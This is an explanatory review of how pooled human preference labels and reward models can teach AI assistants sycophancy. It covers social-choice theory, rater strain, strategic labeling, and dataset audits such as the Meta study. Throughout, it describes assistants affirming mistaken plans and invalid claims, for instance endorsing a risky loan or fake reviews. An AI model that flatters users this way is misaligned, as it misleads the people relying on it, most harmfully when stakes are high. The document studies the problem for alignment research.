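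Many raters supply too few ratings for a reliable line of their own. Raj therefore pulls each person's line toward the average one, and pulls harder when there is less data. The weight on a person's own estimate is

τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² measures how much raters truly differ and V measures how uncertain that person's estimate is. If the two are equal, the method goes halfway between the person's line and the average.

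On PRISM, this reduced the typical error in predicting a person's ratings by 8.6%, from 25.5 points to 23.3. Most of the gain came from the baseline. The method needed at least five ratings from a person to beat the average line, and it made predictions worse for 28% of raters. People who gave few ratings lose the most individuality, which is a problem if they belong to groups the dataset already underrepresents.

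Calibration matters less for the usual kind of preference label. When a rater compares two replies, the baseline adds the same amount to both and cancels out. The slope can make a preference look stronger or weaker, but it can't reverse one as long as it is positive. Calibrated and uncalibrated scores ranked the same replies higher, and both matched the raters' choices 68.3% of the time. So if the reward model ranks the affirming reply first, calibration will leave it first even for a rater who wanted the correction.

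### When many raters shift together

The same rater may also judge differently from day to day. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters who work under prolonged stress or keep reading distressing material come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. This could happen to raters who also screen violent content, or who rank replies to prompts about abuse and self-harm.

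This is a hypothesis, and they present no direct evidence for it from preference ranking. The evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labeling. But their arithmetic argument holds for any state that shifts many raters' choices in the same direction. Ordinary fatigue could be one, if tired people tend to choose the reply that is easier to accept, though they might just choose the shorter one.

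Random mistakes mostly cancel out over a large number of labels, because some favor one reply and some the other. A shared shift does not cancel. Suppose raters in their normal state would split evenly between the affirming reply and the tactful correction. If raters give a fifth of the labels under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the affirming reply, its overall share rises by

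0.20 × 15 = 3 percentage points

The reward model would then be trained on a 53–47 split and score the affirming reply about 0.12 higher. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of raters, so hiring ten times as many under the same conditions wouldn't change the lead.

Shared working conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in teams of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between members of the same team. Their labels would provide as much statistical information as those of about 48 independent people.

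Quality checks tend to flag individuals who stand out. Zhang and colleagues used attention tests and had people review the raters' written explanations. Petrova and colleagues had an AI model watch for lazy answers and removed under 1.6% of their participants. Such checks can catch someone who clicks at random, but they may miss a strained rater who is paying full attention and can explain the choice. If most of the team has shifted in the same direction, a check on agreement could flag the one person who hasn't.

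Timestamped labels with rater identities would make the problem easier to find. A company could check whether the same person, given similar prompts and the same instructions, chooses more validating replies late in a shift or after a run of distressing prompts. Outside researchers usually can't do this because they lack records of what each rater saw and when.

### What a different pool of raters could change

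Rebalancing the rater pool can move the pooled result only as far as the groups differ. Suppose 60% of younger raters and 50% of older ones prefer the affirming reply to the tactful correction. A pool with equal numbers of each would prefer it 55% to 45%, giving it a lead of about 0.20 in the reward model. If 70% of the raters were older, the split would be 53% to 47% and the lead would fall to about 0.12. If both groups split the same way, rebalancing would not change the pooled result, however much people disagreed within each group.

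Limited evidence suggests that rebalancing rater demographics would have a modest effect on flattery, but a large effect remains possible. Rebalancing may still be worthwhile for other reasons. Raters who write their own prompts ask about their own concerns, so a pool with more Brazilians or retired people would cover subjects a narrower pool might miss. Rebalancing could also correct for tastes that do vary with age, such as those behind the differences in model rankings.

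A representative pool of raters would not necessarily reward flattery less. If most of the public prefers validation, as a small majority did in the three-assistant experiment, a perfect sample will too. Replacing the raters also would not fix a problem in the working conditions, since the new raters would work under the same conditions.

Changing the raters also has little effect if the replies they compare are too similar. Zhang and colleagues replaced PRISM's raters with an AI judge that always chose the reply closer to a particular value, such as tradition. The judge was in effect a pool of raters with identical tastes. Models trained on its choices among PRISM's original replies, which came from 21 different models, expressed that value hardly more than before. When one model instead wrote deliberately different replies for the judge to compare, the trained models beat their original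 versions on that value about 70% to 90% of the time. By the same logic, raters who want pushback can't choose it if both replies endorse the loan.

Developers could recruit raters by their taste for pushback instead of their demographics. PRISM's participants each wrote a few sentences on how they wanted an AI to behave, and a company could use similar statements, or choices between test replies, to find people who like being challenged. It would then have to decide how many of them to hire, which it couldn't work out from census figures.

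## How pooling turns different tastes into one score

Once a company has chosen its raters, it still has to combine their conflicting preferences into one score per reply. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the pooled labels already applies a voting rule from the 18th century, so nobody at the company needs to choose a way to settle the disagreements. That rule can favor validation or correction, depending on how many raters want each, how strongly they want it, and which replies they compare.

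### The voting rule inside the reward model

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company that runs it asks customers which replies they find more helpful. Some replies mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most of the customers have high incomes and would rather read about other topics, so training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, while the students who need the money lose a lot.

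Income is the hidden context in that example. In the loan case it is each rater's taste for pushback. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved what a pooled score does with hidden context of any kind. Take all the candidate replies to a prompt. For each one, find the probability that a random rater would prefer it to another candidate drawn at random. That probability is the reply's Borda count, and the theorem is that

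score(a) > score(b) exactly when Borda(a) > Borda(b)

So the reward model ranks the replies just as an election under Borda's rule would.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Fitting stops when no change to any reply's score would reduce the total penalty. For a reply a with score r(a), that happens when

average over c of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(c)))) = Borda(a)

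where c is a randomly drawn reply. The left side is how often the reward model expects a to win, and the right side is how often it really wins. If the left side were smaller, raising r(a) would improve the fit. Since the left side grows with r(a), a reply that wins more often must end up with a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace this equation back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments.

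The theorem describes an ideal case with unlimited labels, so chance plays no part, and with raters who compare every pair of replies equally often. It also lets each reply's score vary independently of the others. In practice, comparisons are sparse, and one network scores every reply to every prompt, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that when scores are linked in this way, a reward model can rank two replies in the wrong order even if every rater agrees about them.

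Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem in a small simulation. Raters agreed on the value of some options but were divided on others, which half of them valued highly and half gave no value. The divisive options had the higher average value, but the learned scores closely followed the Borda count, which ranks many of the uncontroversial options above the divisive ones.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that, even when raters disagree, the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average value if raters' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same pattern for every reply. Random differences in mood might roughly meet these conditions, but tastes for pushback probably don't, since someone who dislikes one correction is likely to dislike the next.

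### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 70% of raters mildly prefer the affirming reply to the tactful correction, and 30% strongly prefer the correction. Utility is a number for how much a rater values a reply. Let the mild preference be a utility difference of 1 and the strong one a difference of 4. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each rater chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry formula, so that people with mild preferences waver and people with strong ones rarely do. On that assumption:

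| Raters | Share | Utility difference | Chance of choosing the affirming reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly prefer affirmation | 70% | 1 | 73.1% |
| Strongly prefer correction | 30% | 4 | 1.8% |

The affirming reply's share of all comparisons is

0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 0.517

It wins 51.7% of the time, and the reward model scores it about 0.07 higher. But the average utility difference, counting affirmation as positive, is

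0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5

By that measure the correction is better by half a point, and the pooled score ranks the two replies the wrong way round.

Strength of feeling has some influence on the score. If every rater always chose the reply they preferred, the affirming reply would win 70% of comparisons and lead by about 0.85. Its actual lead is much smaller because the mild majority often picks the correction. But this influence is limited, because nobody can choose a reply more than 100% of the time. The minority already picks the correction in 98.2% of its comparisons, so caring ten times as much would barely change its labels. Even if those raters picked the correction every time, the affirming reply would still win 51.2% of comparisons.

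If the tastes are reversed, so that 70% of people mildly prefer the correction and 30% strongly prefer affirmation, the correction wins 51.7% of comparisons even though average utility favors affirmation by 0.5. Pooling now underweights the people who want validation. In general, it underweights whichever group is small and has strong preferences, so its effect on flattery depends on what that group wants.

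Nobody knows which version is closer to the truth. The three-assistant experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues didn't measure how much people would have minded getting a different assistant. People who want pushback might care more because they are trying to avoid a serious mistake, or people who want validation might care more because they came to the assistant upset.

It is also debatable whether the reversed ranking is an error, since most raters do prefer the affirming reply. The ranking is wrong by the standard of average utility, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Average utility also measures only how much raters value each reply, not whether the loan is a good idea. In the reversed example, maximizing it would mean endorsing the plan.

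### What anonymous labels leave open

If each rater gives only one anonymous label, a developer can't detect the minority with strong preferences in the data and adjust for it. Compare the 70–30 population with one in which everyone slightly prefers the affirming reply, by a utility difference of 0.07. The affirming reply wins 51.7% of comparisons in both, but the correction has the higher average utility in the 70–30 population, while the affirming reply has the higher average in the other. Collecting more labels of this kind would make the 51.7% estimate more precise without showing which population produced it.

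Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a general version of this point with two small populations. In the first, half the raters prefer reply b to reply a by 3 points, and the other half prefer a by 1. In the second, half prefer b by 1 and half prefer a by 3. If people always pick the reply they prefer, both populations split 50–50, even though b is better on average in the first and a is better in the second. Any method that turns those labels into a ranking must rank the replies the same way for both populations, so it is wrong for at least one.

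Gölz and colleagues extend the problem to many replies. In their example, a small minority places great value on one reply, while everyone else slightly prefers all the others to it. The sizes of the two groups balance so that every pair of replies splits 50–50. No voting rule can then find the reply with the highest average utility except by guessing. (They call the worst-case loss from such failures distortion.)

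A second label from each rater would help tell the two populations apart. Suppose every rater judged the loan replies twice, with independent answers. In the 70–30 population, about 71% would give the same answer both times, because the strong minority almost never changes its answer. In the indifferent population, only about 50% would. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater can be enough to recover the mix of tastes, under some conditions on how those tastes vary. They add that the time a rater takes to choose can indicate how strongly the rater feels.

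Asking a rater the same question again would not work well, because raters may remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent. A developer would do better to ask each rater about several similar situations and record who gave each answer.

Pooling can lose the strength of preferences across queries as well as across people. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, show that this happens even with unlimited, error-free comparisons when a model has to treat different queries alike. In their example, with three queries and three strategies for answering them, one strategy is never the best for any single query but has the highest total utility, and the Borda count does not select it. The same problem could arise with a single rater, who might badly want a warning about a loan but only slightly prefer praise for a haiku. If the model can't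 distinguish the two kinds of prompt, the two labels count equally.

Developers can at least find signs of hidden context in anonymous labels. In another experiment, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to give each reply a range of scores instead of one number. They used the HH dataset, where some labels reflect which reply is more helpful and others which is less harmful. They had an AI model relabel half of the data by the opposite criterion, so that the prompt no longer revealed which criterion applied. When trained on helpfulness labels alone, one version of their method attributed 89% of the variation in utility to the replies themselves. The figure was 77% for harmlessness labels alone and 53% for the mixture. From a drop like this, a developer can infer that the labels mix different standards or tastes, but not which reply would serve the raters best.

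### How a third reply changes the winner

With only two replies, the Borda winner is the reply that wins more comparisons. Adding a third reply can change the result even if no one changes their preference between the first two.

Suppose 55% of raters rank the affirming reply first, the tactful correction second and the blunt correction last. The other 45% want a correction, so they all rank the affirming reply last, but they might put either the tactful or the blunt correction first. For simplicity, suppose also that raters always choose the reply they rank higher. The table gives each reply's average win rate against the other two.

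| Reply | If the 45% put the tactful correction first | If the 45% put the blunt correction first |
|---|---|---|
| Affirming | (55 + 55) / 2 = 55% | (55 + 55) / 2 = 55% |
| Tactful correction | (45 + 100) / 2 = 72.5% | (45 + 55) / 2 = 50% |
| Blunt correction | (45 + 0) / 2 = 22.5% | (45 + 45) / 2 = 45% |

If the 45% put the tactful correction first, it wins easily. A majority still prefers the affirming reply to it, but everyone prefers it to the blunt correction, and that unanimous preference outweighs its narrow loss to the affirming reply. If the 45% put the blunt correction first, the affirming reply wins. In both cases, 55% of raters like the affirming reply best and 45% like it least, so the result depends on which tone the people who want a correction prefer. Out of every 100 raters, the tactful correction wins if more than 10 of those 45 put it first.

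The fitted scores can also get the winner of a direct comparison wrong. When all 45% put the tactful correction first, the best-fitting scores place it about 0.53 above the affirming reply. That gap implies that about 63% of raters choose the tactful correction over the affirming reply, but only 45% do. One score per reply can't reproduce all three results, and the best overall fit has a larger error on this comparison than on the other two.

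Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda's rule favors replies that many people find acceptable over replies with narrower but more enthusiastic support. In this example, that helps the tactful correction. But which reply is the compromise depends on the candidates. If the choices were lavish praise, a friendly answer that leaves out the repayment problem, and a tactful correction, the friendly answer would be the middle option. Because few people rank it last, Borda's rule could then favor this sycophantic answer even though it is rarely anyone's first choice.

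### Which comparisons raters make

The theorem's assumption about equal comparisons matters because the fitting procedure can give some pairs more weight than others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when no set of scores can match all the preferences, the procedure finds the closest match, weighting each pair by how often raters compared it. Preferences about rarely compared pairs therefore have little influence. Halpern and colleagues accordingly define a reply's Borda count relative to the replies that developers draw for comparison.

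In the earlier case where everyone prefers the tactful correction to the blunt one, the tactful correction ranks first because it is often compared with a blunt reply and is always preferred. If blunt replies make up less than 10% of the replies drawn, these comparisons become too rare to keep it ahead, and the affirming reply ranks first instead. This could well happen in practice, because a model already trained to be polite may seldom write a blunt reply.

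Near-duplicates have a similar effect. Suppose the candidates are one tactful correction, one blunt correction and nine trivially different versions of the affirming reply. The blunt correction is now only one candidate in eleven, and the affirming replies win. With a single affirming reply, the tactful correction would have won. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that chatbots may often produce very similar replies, which makes this weakness of Borda's rule more serious for them than for, say, a vote on where to eat. If developers draw comparisons from the output of a model that usually affirms users, that habit can affect which reply the raters appear to prefer.

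Adding many blunt replies would have the opposite effect, giving the tactful correction more easy wins. Developers who want to know what raters think of tactful corrections need to watch which other replies they compare them with. Gölz and colleagues find that the worst failures occur when developers don't draw the two replies in a pair independently, for example when they always pair particular kinds of reply.

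Sometimes no ranking fits the pooled preferences. Suppose a third of raters rank the replies affirming, tactful, blunt. Another third rank them tactful, blunt, affirming. The last third want the criticism straight or not at all, and rank them blunt, affirming, tactful. Each rater is consistent, but two-thirds prefer affirming to tactful, two-thirds prefer tactful to blunt, and two-thirds prefer blunt to affirming. To match these majorities, the Bradley–Terry model would have to score affirming 0.69 above tactful, tactful 0.69 above blunt, and blunt 0.69 above affirming, which is impossible. Its best fit gives all three replies the same score and predicts a 50–50 split for every pair.

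Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, add that the disagreements a reward model has to settle depend on which replies it can tell apart. A crude model might give the affirming reply and the tactful correction equal scores because both are warm. A more capable model can separate them, but it still has to choose between people's tastes, and it has more preferences to reconcile that may not fit a single ranking. Dong and colleagues found on several datasets that the overall fit was often best at an intermediate level of detail.

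### Why agreement can survive when opinions cancel

So far, pooling could favor either flattery or pushback. A better argument that it favors flattery starts from the reward model's input, which includes the user's prompt as well as the reply. The prompt often reveals the user's opinion, even though the input doesn't identify the rater.

Suppose half of all users support a four-day working week and half oppose it. Each user judges replies to their own prompts and gets 1 more unit of utility from a reply that agrees with them than from one that disagrees. If the prompts give no hint of the writer's opinion, a reply in favor of the four-day week wins half of its comparisons with a reply against it, so both positions get the same score.

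If the prompts reveal the writer's opinion, supporters and opponents each choose the reply that agrees with them 73.1% of the time. The reward model can then fit the labels by giving one extra point to whichever reply agrees with the opinion in the prompt. Opinions about the working week still cancel across the population, but the wish for agreement doesn't, because both sides share it.

An assistant that mirrors each user will then beat one that always takes the same side. Compared with an assistant that always supports the four-day week, the mirroring assistant ties among supporters and wins 73.1% of comparisons among opponents:

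0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.731 = 0.616

Mirroring each user's opinion would win even if one opinion were much more popular. With 70% of users in favor, mirroring would beat constant support in 56.9% of comparisons. As long as there are some users on each side, no fixed position for or against can do as well.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, include this dependence on the prompt in their definition of agreement, which measures how strongly a reply endorses the position the user's message conveys. The user may state that position outright, as in "I believe climate change is a hoax", imply it by asking why so-called experts lie about the climate, or reveal it over several messages. If raters favor replies that endorse the user's position, a reward model can learn to reward agreement in general. Shapira and colleagues show that later training can amplify this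 bias but can't create it, so it must come from the reward model's score.

Before Siththaranjan and colleagues relabeled half of the HH data, they trained reward models on the original labels, expecting the criterion behind each label to be hidden. But most of the prompts with harmlessness labels were attempts to provoke harmful answers, while most of those with helpfulness labels were ordinary requests. The reward models learned to distinguish the two kinds of prompt and applied the matching criterion. This shows that a reward model can learn to score replies differently depending on the kind of message the user sent, though the experiment did not test flattery.

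Agreeable responses can score higher even if no rater likes flattery. A rater may endorse the cryptocurrency plan out of an honest mistake. If the same person wrote the prompt, the mistake appears in both the prompt and the label. The reward model can then learn that agreeing with the user predicts approval.

This explanation depends heavily on author-coupled labeling. If strangers judged the four-day-week replies, they would choose according to their own opinions, which would be unrelated to the prompt writer's. Replies that agree with the writer would then have no advantage, unless the strangers like to see other people affirmed. A stranger may also see the loan plan more clearly than the person who came up with it.

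Several other things can weaken the argument. Many prompts, such as a request to fix computer code, may reveal no opinion for the assistant to mirror. People may also prefer a balanced reply to one that takes their side. The five-country survey by Zhang and colleagues hints at this, although it did not ask people to defend a position of their own. Finally, if users who are wrong can recognize a good correction and value it more than agreement, the accurate reply will get the higher score.

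Tastes for pushback can cancel out, just as opinions can. Suppose 55% of raters prefer agreement and 45% prefer a challenge, each by a utility difference of 1. The agreeing reply then wins only 52.3% of comparisons, instead of the 73.1% it would win if every rater preferred agreement. The argument for a large lean toward flattery therefore holds only if a large majority prefers agreement. The three-assistant experiment found that a small majority of people seeking personal advice preferred validation, which would support a small lean.

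One person's labels on one topic can't show whether that person favors, say, a four-day week or favors replies that agree with them, because the same reply satisfies both preferences. Pooling labels from many people with different opinions cancels out most of their positions on the topic and leaves mostly the preference for agreement. That preference still comes from the raters, but pooling turns thousands of particular opinions into one general habit of agreeing and applies it to everyone, including the people who asked to be challenged.

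### Labeling to win

All of these examples assume that raters report their real preferences. Under Borda's rule, raters sometimes have a reason to misreport them, and the theorem implies that the same problem applies to reward models.

When everyone prefers the tactful correction to the blunt one, the affirming reply loses even though 55% of raters like it best. Those raters could change the result by lying when they compare the two corrections and picking the blunt one, which they like least. If they all did this, the tactful correction's average win rate would fall from 72.5% to 45%, and the affirming reply would win with the same 55% as before. Only 36 of every 100 raters would need to lie for the affirming reply to win.

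People who want a correction can do the same. When the 45% put the blunt correction first, the affirming reply, which they like least, wins. If more than 10 of every 100 raters from this group pretended to prefer the tactful correction to the blunt one, the tactful correction would win instead. So strategic labeling can make an assistant more or less flattering.

People can also gain by exaggerating their ratings. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of three people who rate a reply from 0 to 10. Two give it a 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3. The third person can lower the average from 5 to 4, closer to their real opinion, by reporting 0 instead of 3. Exaggerating wouldn't help with a median, which would be 6 either way, but every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards a dishonest vote.

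These arguments are about incentives, not observations of what raters do. A paid worker who compares replies for an hour probably doesn't care enough about the finished assistant to plan such a campaign, and one person's labels would hardly matter among hundreds of thousands. The worker would also need some idea of how others were voting. Conitzer and colleagues accept that ignorance of other people's preferences can reduce manipulation, but caution that developers often can't guarantee this ignorance. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists resistance to strategic manipulation among the field's unsolved problems.

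An organized group of users who want a more agreeable assistant, or a more critical one, would have a stronger motive and more votes. Their labels would also be hard to spot, because a rater who picks the blunt correction only to lower the tactful one's score leaves the same record as a rater who likes plain speaking.

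## What real preference data reward

A pooled score can favor either validation or correction. To find out which one raters have favored in practice, researchers compare the preferred and rejected replies in an existing preference dataset.

### Early evidence that raters reward agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analyzed 15,000 pairs of replies from the part of the HH dataset that concerns helpfulness. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was more empathetic, and which better matched the user's views. They then fitted a formula much like the Bradley–Terry model:

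P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₃f₂₃)))

Each f is 1 if reply a has more of a feature, −1 if reply b has more, and 0 if they don't differ. Each w is a weight estimated from the raters' choices, and a large positive weight means raters tended to prefer replies with more of that feature.

Using 23 features, the formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not been fitted to, close to the roughly 72% that a large reward model trained on the same data achieved. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness. The reward for accuracy can therefore offset the penalty for disagreeing when a reply correctly points out a user's mistake.

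This feature covers more than flattery. A reply that gives a vegetarian recipe to someone who asked for one also matches that person's preferences. The analysis also relied on GPT-4 to judge which reply was more truthful. Where GPT-4 did not detect that the user was right, the formula could attribute the reply's success to agreement rather than accuracy.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and showed paid workers two replies to a user who believed one of them. One reply agreed persuasively, while the other corrected the user and explained why the belief was wrong. The workers could not look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but did so less often when the misconception was harder to recognize.

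The researchers also scored these replies with the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2. For the hardest misconceptions, the sycophantic reply scored higher than the explained correction 45% of the time. When the correction had no explanation, the sycophantic reply scored higher 95% of the time across all the misconceptions. Raters and reward models may therefore reject a correction because it is curt or unhelpful. The sycophantic replies were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers had generated 4,096 candidates for each misconception and used another reward model to pick the best.

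### Advice about personal problems

Requests for advice often contain no claim that can be checked, so Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, looked at how far replies protect the user's self-image. They found 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. About two-thirds came from PRISM, and the rest came from a large collection of chatbot conversations and a dataset labeled by AI.

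The preferred replies offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, such as hedged suggestions instead of plain instructions. They were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem, or to recommend only ways of coping when the user might need to act, for example by leaving a bad relationship. The authors classify validation and indirect language as matters of wording, and the other two behaviors as matters of content. The preferred replies were therefore softer in tone, but there was no clear evidence that they were more sycophantic in substance.

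Raters may have had little chance to choose between replies that differed in substance. Cheng and colleagues tested eight models on a separate set of advice questions, and the models accepted the user's framing 90% of the time, compared with 60% for people. If two replies each have an independent 90% chance of accepting the framing, both will accept it in 81% of pairs, and only 18% of pairs will have one reply that accepts it and one that challenges it.

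The final version of *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that preference datasets reward social sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta describe its results across four datasets as statistically significant but small.

### Separating warranted from unwarranted agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues carried out the most detailed audit so far. They used an AI model to grade replies with the two-step scheme described earlier. The model scores each reply from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation), and uses the validity of the user's claim to determine whether the agreement or pushback was inappropriate.

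To check the grader, three of the authors labeled 299 replies. The grader matched their majority label on 92% of them. In all 24 mismatches, it flagged inappropriate agreement and the majority did not, so it probably overstates how common sycophancy is.

The audit covered HH, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled up to 50,000 examples from each and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. This left 41,783 examples. Their main measure is a win–loss margin:

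margin = P(preferred reply is more validating) − P(preferred reply is less validating)

A pair counts as a tie if both replies have the same score on the scale. A margin of zero would mean raters chose the more validating reply as often as the less validating one. The last column of the table leaves out ties and is calculated from the published figures.

| Dataset | Preferred reply more validating | Tie | Preferred reply less validating | Margin | More validating, without ties |
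|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% | 52% |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. When the replies differed, raters in HH and Chatbot Arena chose the more validating one 59% of the time. In a reward model, that split would give the more validating reply a lead of about 0.36, compared with about 0.10 for the split in Community Alignment.

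The margin partly measures tone. The tactful correction of the loan plan would probably count as a soft challenge (score 1) and the blunt one as a strong challenge (score 0). A rater who prefers the tactful correction would therefore add to the margin, even though both replies warn the user about the same danger.

The flags for inappropriate replies come closer to measuring sycophancy. In Chatbot Arena, only the preferred reply agreed inappropriately in 10.9% of comparisons, and only the rejected one did in 8.8%. The margin was +2.0% there, +2.3% in HH and +0.1% in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues take these small margins as further evidence that the preference for validation weakens when it is unwarranted.

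However, much of that weakening comes from ties. A yes-or-no flag produces more ties than a seven-step scale, and at least 80% of comparisons in each dataset were tied on the flag. When only one reply agreed inappropriately, raters preferred that reply 58% of the time in HH and 55% in Chatbot Arena, close to the 59% for validation in general. Raters were evenly split only in Community Alignment.

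Raters also disliked unjustified criticism. When only one reply in a pair pushed back inappropriately, raters chose the other reply 74% of the time in Chatbot Arena, 59% in HH and about 61% in Community Alignment. This preference is sensible, but a reward model that can't tell justified from unjustified criticism may learn to penalize both.

### Where the preference for validation is strongest

If human feedback broadly teaches flattery, the more validating reply should win even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this by grouping the comparisons according to whether the user's claim was valid and what it was about. The table gives the win–loss margin for some of these groups.

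| User's claim | HH | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1% | +12.1% | −3.2% |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6% | +7.9% | −1.5% |
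| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In HH and Community Alignment, the margins are larger for valid claims than for invalid moral claims. That fits the innocent explanation that raters reward agreement because the user is right. But Chatbot Arena's largest margin in the table, +23.4%, is for invalid moral claims. The moral category includes, for example, a user who plans to post fake reviews of a negligent landlord from several accounts.

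Some of these figures are imprecise because Bhattacharjee and colleagues included any group with more than 100 comparisons. In a group near that minimum, chance alone could move a margin by about 13 points in either direction. A true margin could therefore be well below +23.4%, though zero would be unlikely even in a group that small.

The margins also depended on how the user came across. For valid claims, the margin in Chatbot Arena was +21.8% when the user seemed defensive or unwilling to hear criticism, and +13.4% when the user seemed open to it. HH and Community Alignment showed the same pattern. But for invalid claims from users who seemed open to criticism, the Chatbot Arena margin was −3.5%. People slightly preferred the less validating reply in these cases, which suggests that some people who ask for criticism do reward it.

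Higher stakes did not consistently make raters favor correction. Between low-stakes and high-stakes claims, the margin in favor of sycophantic replies fell from 12.5% to 2.9% in HH but rose from 7.8% to 16.3% in Chatbot Arena. It stayed close to zero in Community Alignment. The increase in Chatbot Arena is worrying because sycophantic replies can do the most harm when the stakes are high.

Community Alignment's margin was +0.7% among English-speaking raters, so the dataset's many languages do not explain its small overall margin. But American raters in the dataset favored validation of false factual claims by +10.1%. That figure comes from 375 comparisons based on about 125 choices and could be due to chance, but it is still a reason not to treat Community Alignment as proof that careful data collection removes the problem. Meta also built the dataset, and several people worked on both it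 and the audit.

### How much this weakens the usual explanation

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that annotators generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter. The preference is modest, differs between datasets, and is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. They propose the narrower explanation that particular mixtures of claims, users and instructions reward validation, and suggest that a developer could find those parts of a dataset and give them less weight.

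This is a convincing argument that the preference for flattery is not universal. It is less convincing for Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users favored validation of invalid moral claims, especially when the stakes were high.

Errors by the grader may also make the preference look weaker than it is, because random errors pull the measured margin toward zero. Two other AI graders also found positive margins in all three datasets, but any two of the three graders agreed on which reply was more validating, or that the replies tied, only 54% to 61% of the time.

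A bigger limitation is that Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these labels, though they did train models with AI judges in a separate experiment. If most users in a dataset are right, agreeing with them predicts approval. A reward model could learn this as a general rule and may apply it to the would-be borrower too. Whether it does depends on how well it can recognize a bad plan.

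Nor does the size of the margin determine what a reward model learns. Shapira and colleagues show that, when the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences, the average reward for agreement depends on the average log-odds that the agreeing reply wins, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is its chance of winning. Suppose it wins 60% of the time in nine pairings out of ten and only 1% of the time in the tenth. It then wins 54.1% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds are

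0.9 × 0.405 + 0.1 × (−4.595) = −0.095

The reward model would score agreement slightly lower on average, even though agreement wins more often. A few corrections that nearly everyone prefers can outweigh many slight preferences for validation.

Models can also become sycophantic before they are trained on any preference labels. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models at each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After training on example answers, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they would after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and three of those four were for one model, OLMo 3.

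These results count against preference training as the main cause in those models. They are weaker evidence about human taste, because open models often learn from preference labels produced by AI. They also don't rule out a larger effect in a commercial assistant that learns from millions of users' clicks.

### Whether it matters who wrote the prompt

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that author-coupled labeling produces more sycophantic reward models and assistants than labeling by independent raters, because a person who wrote a mistaken prompt may rely on the same mistake when judging the replies.

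They do not test the conjecture, but the three datasets in the Meta audit offer a rough check:

- **Chatbot Arena** is author-coupled, because voters write their own prompts.
- **Community Alignment** is largely author-coupled, because raters wrote all the later messages in each conversation.
- **HH** is harder to classify. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe its crowdworkers as playing the role of a user and choosing replies as if the requests were their own. Even a worker who typed the message might not hold the belief in it.

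HH has the largest overall margin and Community Alignment by far the smallest. If author-coupling were the main influence, HH should have a smaller margin than both Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. The results for invalid moral claims fit the conjecture better in one respect, since the margin was +23.4% in Chatbot Arena and only +3.4% in HH. But it was −2.3% in Community Alignment, where raters also wrote many of the messages.

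This doesn't refute the conjecture, because the datasets differ in many ways besides who wrote the prompts. Chatbot Arena's voters are anonymous volunteers who say which reply they personally prefer. Community Alignment's raters were paid, came from five countries, and took part in a project about differences in values, which may have led them to judge more carefully. The topics also differ, with about 92% of the HH examples involving factual claims, compared with 59% in Community Alignment, which has far more claims about morality and the user's character. Any of these differences could hide an effect of author-coupling or create the appearance of one.

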